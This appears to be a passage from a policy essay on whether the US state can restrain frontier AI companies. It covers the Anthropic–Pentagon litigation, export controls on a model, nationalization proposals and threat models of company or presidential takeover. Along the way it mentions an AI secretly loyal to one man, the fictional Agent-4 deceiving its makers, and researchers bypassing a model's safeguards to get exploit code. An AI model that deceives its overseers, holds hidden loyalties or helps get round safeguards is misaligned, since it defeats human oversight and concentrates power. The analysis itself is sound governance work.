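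Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown* became the usual guide to such cases. In his view, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In 1952 the Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Truman's government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using that power, which Congress let lapse the next year. A president who seized an AI company today without a new law would probably be in a weak legal position.

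Congress could pass such a law quickly if it were frightened enough. The Constitution would then require the government to pay "just compensation". At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. The price would be an obstacle in normal times, but much less of one if Congress believed the company was about to overthrow it.

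*Youngstown* protects companies less than it may seem to. It restricts what a president can do alone, and the steel companies had not broken the law. Police need only a warrant to search the offices of people suspected of planning a coup, and a president can send troops if people resist federal law by force. The decision also came eight weeks after the seizure, and the government held the mills for most of that time. Truman could return the mills undamaged, but a government that held an AI company for eight weeks could copy its model weights and learn its methods, and officials would still know those methods after a court ordered them to give the company back.

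### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and it cleared Anthropic's Claude for classified systems first, according to KIOS's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, then reviewed the contracts. He was alarmed to find terms that barred commanders from planning operations that might cause explosions, and he feared that a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation", according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. He did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time.

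In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to Lawfare. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that he feared too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the same danger. Hegseth's side saw Anthropic as a private company trying to decide how the armed forces could fight.

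On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would either use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, or declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop contractors from using it. These threats were inconsistent, since they implied both that the military needed Claude and that Claude was too dangerous to use. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the first threat, warning that using the act this way would destroy bipartisan support for it. By Friday the government had apparently dropped that threat. President Trump told all agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to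 foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the government's action under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In August, Lin held that the § 3252 designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the Act by two votes to one.

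ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the designation depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task, because Anthropic trains Claude and could alter it in an update. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions. The majority's reasoning would apply to nearly any AI supplier, because every developer trains its own model and can change it. It would give a cautious government grounds to exclude a company it suspected of planting a secret loyalty in its model, even without proof.

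On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

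So far neither side has given way. The Pentagon never got Claude on the terms it wanted. Anthropic lost its military business, which it says has cost it billions of dollars, but it completed the largest stock market listing on record. The day after the listing, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

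Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon does not pass the test of sovereignty, because a supplier may decline a contract and Anthropic disobeyed no order. The company also said that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions" (quoted in WTOP News, *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic*, 2026). The dispute does show that a rich AI company can lose the military as a customer and still refuse to change its position.

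### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June, the US government directly ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 that did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic switched both models off the same day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the ban the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

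The Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the government's case. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, too dangerous for general release, so a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could threaten national security. The bypass that led to the order may have been harmless, but at first officials had only Anthropic's word for that.

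On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, a large allocation of computing power and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

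Anthropic complied with the order within hours and made lasting concessions to get its models back online. The government also compromised, lifting the ban in return for promises that were mostly voluntary, some of which continued existing cooperation. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and that investors would not like a company whose products the government could turn off at any time. A company that no longer needed investors or customers would be under much less pressure to comply.

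The order also left the most dangerous use of the models legal. Anthropic kept their weights, and the ban covered only its foreign employees, so its American staff could have kept using Mythos 5 for research. In most of the scenarios, a company gets its decisive lead through such research.

### The threat of more export controls

In October 2026 Michael suggested that the government could do this again. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents his remarks as a vow. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) makes them sound milder. A White House official had already named export controls as a possible way to discipline AI companies, and interviewers asked Michael whether he thought them appropriate. He said yes and mentioned the Justice Department's powers and past controls on encryption. He also had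 a new official role in dealing with the companies, as a vice chair of the White House's AI task force.

Michael's main evidence was the June order. He said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model that the government knew people could misuse, and was under export controls within two hours, a figure that is Michael's own. Politico also reported that officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that he resisted, according to Bove. The threat is credible because the government has already carried it out once, and DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

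Export controls on encryption are a less helpful precedent than Michael implied. In the 1990s programmers challenged them as limits on free speech and won some of their cases, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of the rules. If the government used export controls to punish an uncooperative company rather than to keep a specific technology from foreigners, the company could also claim retaliation, as Anthropic successfully did before Judge Lin.

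### Why the state might still fail to act

A government can have all these powers and still use them too late. The government's review of new models is voluntary and covers models that companies plan to release. Even a 30-day review could be too slow during an intelligence explosion, and a company hiding a plot would not submit its best model. In Kastner's fictional scenario, the oversight committee starts work after the AI it supervises has become loyal to one man.

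The government may also need the company too much to stop it. In mid-July 2026 the US Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month it told them to ignore that instruction for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, was still using Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency's senior officials argued that without it, finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder.

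Government dependence on AI in general is growing fast. In June, Michael said that monthly users in government had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. Even so, the Pentagon moved away from Claude for most purposes, and by September it was close to transferring all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It could do this because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold models that were nearly as good. The exception was cyber defence, where officials thought Mythos was much better than the alternatives. If one company had such a lead in every field, the government might need so many exceptions that the ban had no practical effect.

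A government that cannot do without a company's model may seize the company instead of boycotting it. The seizure would work only if enough of the engineers stayed and the model followed its new owners' instructions.

Fear of China makes restraint harder. Warren and Kim said that misusing the Defense Production Act would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Michael cited the same competition when he argued that Anthropic should accept fewer limits on military AI. A company that wanted to avoid supervision could tell either side that supervision would help Beijing, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

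A president may also not want to act. In late September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to Phillips, he had also said that existing laws gave the government enough power to deal with threats from AI. His administration had used that power against Anthropic three months earlier, so he is evidently willing to restrain a particular company when he sees a reason, but it is less certain that he would restrain one he regarded as a friend.

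The stock market could add to this reluctance, because many more voters will lose money when officials criticise a listed company. Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 at the end of their first day to about $87.63 before trading opened on the second, the day of Michael's television interview. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the timing.

The law can also delay the state. Judge Lin's ruling rightly protected Anthropic from an official who wanted to punish it for speaking. But the same protections would apply to a company planning to take over the government, until officials had evidence of the plan.

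### Whether to nationalize the companies

If officials cannot trust themselves to act in time, they could take over the companies in advance. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. At Anthropic's offer price, half of the company would cost about $750 billion if the government paid for it.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take AI from its owners without paying them. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and says that taking it from them is a question of sovereignty. He points out that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that the company goes on building it. Outsiders cannot tell whether such predictions are sincere or meant to impress investors. Ackerman considers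 either possibility a good reason not to leave the companies in charge.

Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies, but the act no longer includes a power to requisition property. Confiscation without payment would also violate the Constitution's requirement of compensation. Congress could lawfully buy the companies, as France did with several industries in the 1980s, but he rejects that model because it would reward the owners.

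In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of nationalization, including "soft" nationalization, by which he means government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He mainly argues that competition reveals which ideas work. If the government owned AI companies, officials would instead have to choose which firms and technical methods to support. He also thinks government ownership threatens free speech, and he prefers broad taxes and general rules.

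Thierer has the better argument while several companies compete, because the government can turn from one supplier to another, whereas a nationalized industry would probably have only one. But his argument weakens if one company gains sole control of superhuman AI, because there would then be no competition to protect. General rules would not help much either if the company could ignore them.

Ackerman's proposal to nationalize AI companies has a different weakness. He fears how deeply these companies are becoming part of the security state, but nationalization would give that state their technology. Control of it would pass to whoever was president, who would already command an army.

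Thierer cites reports that senior Trump officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about a less drastic step, acquiring shares or a portion of their profits. A minority shareholding would leave the same executives in control of the models. It would also give the government a financial interest in the companies' growth, and so a reason not to stop them.

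## Merger of the labs with the national security state

A government that bought shares in the companies it was supposed to restrain would have begun to merge with them. Some forecasters expect the merger to go much further. They think neither side will defeat the other, because the companies have the models and engineers, while the state has soldiers, spies and long experience of keeping secrets.

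### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the best-known forecast of this kind in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the US government will not let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, which he compares to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-directed effort he calls the Project. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

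Aschenbrenner writes that the government need not own the laboratories, and might deal with them as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies. He also presents the Project mainly as a prediction, though he plainly thinks the alternatives are worse. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* therefore goes too far when it describes his account as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history.

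He thinks espionage alone would make the Project necessary. A company cannot protect its model weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, because that takes extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres. He also doubts that companies could get through an intelligence explosion safely. For example, a developer's safety measurements might become ambiguous, making it want to delay its next training run by three months, just as it learns that China has stolen its model. He argues that regulators are too slow for such decisions and that competing companies might keep racing.

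Aschenbrenner also fears a coup by a company. He finds it quite plausible that the chief executive of a private laboratory could overthrow the US government without the cooperation of employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. Democracies put their most powerful weapons under elected governments, and he expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon of all. The American armed forces could already seize power, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have held them back. He writes that the special arrangements AI companies made to restrain their own leaders collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman.

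His essay gives dates, so it is possible to check how it has fared.

| Forecast in June 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2025 or 2026, AI brings large technology companies over $100 billion a year | Anthropic and OpenAI together had sales at a rate of about $130 billion a year |
| AI gives a terrifying demonstration, perhaps by hacking critical systems on its own | OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face |
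| In 2026 or 2027, Washington turns sombre and considers an AI Manhattan Project | Trump had refused to slow AI down, but had set up a task force and signed a voluntary accord with the companies |
| Between late 2026 and 2028, the Project gets under way | The leading companies were still separate and competing |
| Democracies form a coalition to develop superintelligence | Ten countries had signed a declaration on supply chains |
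| The intelligence explosion begins by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030 | Not yet due |

The technical forecasts have done better than the political ones. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's 2027 date for AGI needed more scrutiny, and that objection may still prove right. But Aschenbrenner also predicted that AI would by now beat PhDs at raw problem-solving, and in mathematics it arguably has. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) credits unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic systems with resolving hundreds of open problems.

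The coalition is a poor match for the one Aschenbrenner had in mind, which was something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons. The declaration of November 2026 commits its signatories to protect ports, networks and energy supplies and to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Nothing in VOA's account suggests that they will pool researchers or computing power. The ten signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, but not Taiwan, home of TSMC, or the Netherlands, home of ASML.

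Aschenbrenner's range for the Project runs to 2028, so it is not late, and he expected the government to be slow. He recalls that after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full effort to build a bomb began only in December 1941. If a government project followed the Hugging Face break-in after a similar delay of more than two years, it would start in late 2028. The intelligence explosion might have begun by then, according to Aschenbrenner's dates, and he warns that the weights and secrets would already have been stolen if the government acted so late.

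Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. One large difference is that AI companies already have working systems and sell services to hundreds of millions of people, while no company had a working bomb in 1941. Roosevelt could build a project from nothing, but a president today would have to take over, or bargain with, some of the richest companies in the world.

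### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a bargain in more detail. It follows the fictional company OpenBrain to two endings and recommends neither. In October 2027 somebody leaks a memo warning that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest AI, may be working against its makers. The government responds by expanding its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of officials and OpenBrain leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

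The committee then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the Race ending it does, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the Slowdown ending it votes six to four to restrict Agent-4. Researchers confirm that the system has been deceiving them, shut it down and return to models that reason in readable text, so that people can see bad intentions forming. Outside experts join the safety work. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. TBPN Digest (2025), in *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next*, summarises the resulting superintelligence as aligned with the committee.

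Before this is settled, however, the written specification for the AI's behavior is vague about whose orders come first, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top. OpenBrain drafted the specification, although the government has seats on the committee by then. A few people in the project daydream about taking over the world.

Kastner's scenario has the same fictional company, kind of committee and transfer of compute as the Slowdown ending, but it ends with one man in control because the AI is secretly loyal to him. The committee in the Slowdown ending does better because its AI reports honestly and carries out the committee's decisions, which rules about seats or votes cannot ensure.

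### Who commands, who dismisses, who owns

"Merger" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on who controls the AI afterwards.

| Degree of merger | Who can give the AI orders | Who can remove whom | Who owns the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Officials, within the terms of the contract and the limits the company has trained into the model | The state can drop the supplier but not its chief executive | The company |
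| Soft nationalization | The company, subject to the government's bans and conditions | The state cannot formally dismiss executives but can make it expensive to keep them | The company |
| Joint committee | A majority of the officials and company leaders on it | The committee's rules decide, along with what the engineers will accept | Probably the company, though the committee decides how to use them |
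| Single state project | The president, through a chain of command | The president can dismiss the project's head; voters or Congress can remove the president | The state, or a contractor that may not use them freely |

Legal ownership of a model's weights may matter less than physical control of them and the expertise to run them. If the government owned weights stored on a company's servers, it would still need the company's engineers to run them. A company would have little control over weights it owned if they were stored in a military data centre. Aschenbrenner points out that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess an assembled one. The Project he describes would be much more private than that, since researchers might still work for their old employers while handling the finished system.

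Some arrangements would give the state only partial control over AI development. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, reports growing interest in golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety was at risk, but not give the company orders. Kim's own model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company that grew out of a wartime dam and factories after Congress refused to hand them to Henry Ford. A similar approach to AI would put the electricity, data and computing capacity that every developer needs under public control.

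### How far the merger had gone by December 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an executive order of the same day that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Townhall reports that each developer also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside its laboratories.

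The accord gives the state less control than an ordinary military contract does, because none of its terms lets an official give orders to a model or dismiss an executive. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Binding audits would be a mild form of soft nationalization.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force is a coordinating committee, although its name and chairman both suggest Aschenbrenner's Project. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory and that Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator. The Force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be. STL.News'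 *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says it is also expected to examine how companies report break-ins and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. The News International reports that the Force has since adopted a formal charter and is concentrating on rules for reporting breaches, hacks and rogue models.

The members of the Super Intelligence Force include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, they also include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. All of them are officials,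 so the Force is not a joint committee like OpenBrain's. But Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the main donors to Leading the Future. Appointments like his can merge the staff and interests of companies and the government without giving any company a formal seat.

The Force may also know less than its name implies. In late October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still proposing that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials who lack that information cannot tell how close a company is to an intelligence explosion.

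The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. If asked, federal prosecutors should notify the task force when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle. This could help the government build a strong case against a dangerous company. It also gives a few political appointees early warning of every such case, and they could slow a case against a company the president liked. Attorney General Todd Blanche speaks of a "partnership" with Clayton and promises that American innovators will continue to power the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*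 (2026).

People and contracts tie the companies to the armed forces more closely than the accord does. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They included the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and OpenAI's chief product officer at the time. The executives kept their jobs and serve part time. Their commanders can give them lawful orders about their military duties, but not about how their employers train AI. Under classified contracts, the military also uses the companies' models to work with military secrets. But the Pentagon can replace Claude for most purposes, which suggests that the state is becoming tied to the industry and not yet to a single company.

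Developers have also pledged $2.4 billion in computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, according to Townhall. That is about an eighth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. The transfer of rivals' compute in *AI 2027* is far larger.

The strongest government control has been informal. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that the June ban on Anthropic's models and the White House's reported pressure on OpenAI both ended within weeks through private negotiation. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less open, accountable and stable than rule by statute. A president may even influence who runs a company. According to one blogger, TheZvi, in *AI #196*,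 Trump intervened in November, after a sharp fall in the stock market, to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. No American law lets a president appoint the head of a private company, so Trump presumably relied on persuasion or pressure.

In the table's terms, the United States had contracts and occasional soft nationalization at the end of 2026, but neither a joint committee nor a state project. The companies still decided for themselves when to stop. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of both companies separately called for tighter rules and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases. Engadget expects the newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate what the companies have been doing under Trump, which may complicate any closer union.

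### The Chinese arrangement

The Chinese Communist Party can make companies obey without merging them with the state. It has committees inside large companies, and state investors hold small golden shares in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. In 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, from going public two days before trading was due to start, and its founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view for months. The Party can thus remove or silence an executive while leaving the company in private hands, which is much harder for an American president.

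China's command over its companies has not led to a single AI project. In *AI 2027*, China gathers nearly half of its AI compute behind one company during 2026, but several Chinese developers were still competing that year. This may not last, as TheZvi notes that Dan Wang, who writes about China, expects Beijing to crack down on AI. A Chinese company would find it harder than an American one to escape state control, but a Chinese leader who wanted AI loyal to himself would face fewer people able to object than an American leader would.

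### One project or several

Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined the case for a merger in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, published by Forethought in 2024. She compares a single project with the current set of competing companies in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would end the race among Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. A larger lead might let the project slow down for safety. But the project might also alarm Beijing into a greater effort, and then neither side would feel able to slow down.

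A merger's effect on security is also uncertain. Guards and counter-intelligence officers would have fewer organisations to protect, but a single project might need as many chips, buildings and staff as several smaller ones. It would also be a much more valuable target, giving foreign spies reason to attack sooner. The government could help several companies protect themselves without merging them, which weakens the security argument that Aschenbrenner thought was enough by itself to justify a merger.

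Hadshar finds the effect of a merger on power much clearer. The people in charge of a single project would have no Western rivals, would be close to the government and could restrict everyone else's access to advanced AI. She concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good. Aschenbrenner would answer that private competition leaves the model weights open to theft and gives several chief executives a chance at supreme power. His case is strong if theft is unavoidable without a merger, because a rival state would then get everything the companies had. It is much weaker if the government can secure three companies nearly as well as one, because a merger would then eliminate Western rivals for little gain in security.

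Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, favours a looser arrangement than the one in its happier ending. He supports a plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. Several companies in several countries would then approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. That would preserve rivals who could check one another, but it requires the two governments to agree. By mid-November, according to VOA, they had not yet put into operation an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other.

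### AI loyal to a president

A merger would make it much harder for a company to defy the state, because the company would no longer control its best AI. But someone would still command that AI, and in a single state project that would be the president.

Aschenbrenner trusts the president's chain of command because it has lasted for centuries, but throughout that time it has been made up of people, any of whom could refuse to help a president cancel an election. His point about the chief executive who no longer needs his employees applies equally to a president whose AI plans the operation, runs the surveillance and flies the drones. Such an AI would have the singular loyalty that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about, and a president, unlike a chief executive, would not have to hide that loyalty.

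Secrecy would add to the danger. As Aschenbrenner notes, Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating this, he proposes that the Senate confirm the key officials of the government's AI project. Confirmation would help at the start, but it would not show senators what instructions the AI was following two years later.

A joint committee seems safer to the extent that officials and executives can block each other, which depends largely on the voting rules. If the president appoints five of ten members and decisions need six votes, he has to win over only one executive, who may hope for a contract or fear prosecution. The executives likewise need to win over only one official. If the two sides agree, nobody outside has an AI good enough to resist them or even to find out what they have decided.

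An independent company can refuse the government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, although many people object, with some reason, to an unelected executive deciding how the armed forces may use AI. In a single state project, the same refusal would be insubordination, and the president could replace whoever made it. The engineers would still have some of the power that worries people about companies. Whoever trained the project's AI could build a secret loyalty into it, and the army would be using that AI from the first day.

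The project could train its AI to refuse illegal orders from anyone, as a good soldier should. Someone would then have to decide which orders were illegal, quite possibly within hours during a crisis. Even expedited court cases take weeks, as the steel seizure case did in 1952, and the project's own lawyers would work for the president.

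## Warning signs that a company is escaping its state's control

A government can freeze a company's accounts or switch off its data centres only while it controls the police, the banks and the power supply. It has to notice that the company is escaping before it loses that control, preferably while ordinary regulation would still be enough.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks the broader question of whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide it has become too dangerous. His list of what could go wrong is a useful starting point for identifying warning signs.

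### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett begins with a plan for governments to restrain AI development. They would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. They would also inspect one another. He then describes 15 developments, or "pathways", that could make the plan unworkable, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

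| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | None |
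| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Developing a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo because nobody can prove that its developer has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training leaves copies on many machines, and the developer can take one more easily than any outsider. The developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it.

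Barnett uses "company influence" to mean companies lobbying and using their own AI to persuade people. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Voters and legislators can undo this kind of influence, which fits his rating of it as reversible.

He warns that none of the pathways has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before training a model, what it will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to act early rather than wait for clearer signals.

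### What changes when the threat is one company

Governments could lose the power to restrain AI without any company gaining power over its host state, for example if smugglers spread chips through dozens of countries. A company could also overpower its host state even if every chip were in a registered data centre.

If somebody published the weights of a dangerous model, Barnett's plan would probably fail, but a state that feared the company that built the model might benefit, because the company would lose its exclusive access. Barnett also wants governments to limit how many chips small buyers can purchase, so that most chips stay in a few large data centres where officials can find them. That would make it easier to shut a company down, but it would also concentrate compute in the firms most likely to pull ahead.

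In Barnett's chart of which pathways make others worse, only society's dependence on AI adds to company influence. The company scenarios need another link, from a dangerous model to company influence, because a company that kept such a model to itself could use it to win over officials or break into their networks. Its influence might then become irreversible.

If a host state feared only the company's power, it might find a dangerous model easier to contain than Barnett's rating suggests. It would only have to stop the company from running millions of copies, not prove that every copy was gone. Running that many copies takes large data centres. A few hidden copies could still be enough for a serious cyber attack.

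Anyone watching a single company therefore has to measure things that Barnett can mostly leave out, such as how much better its best model is than any model others can use, how much the state depends on the company, and whose instructions its models follow.

### The gap between internal and released models

Public comparisons of AI companies leave out any better model that only a company's own staff can use.

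*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models, which outsiders cannot use, from internally deployed models, which the company uses for privileged work such as AI research, whether or not customers can buy them too. A company could sell its best model to everyone and still have an advantage, because its own staff might run the model with more computing power or fewer safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that internal systems could have fewer safety constraints, but calls this speculative because outsiders know little about them.

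In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models internal and four expected a public release. One researcher thought companies would keep the large model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it. Releases would then continue as usual, and customers would have no reason to suspect that the company was holding a model back.

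The best evidence of a gap between a company's internal and released models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they learned of three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate from a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5.

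These estimates are poor evidence of how much the research sped up, since METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had only about doubled. But they do show that Anthropic was getting daily use from a model nobody else could buy.

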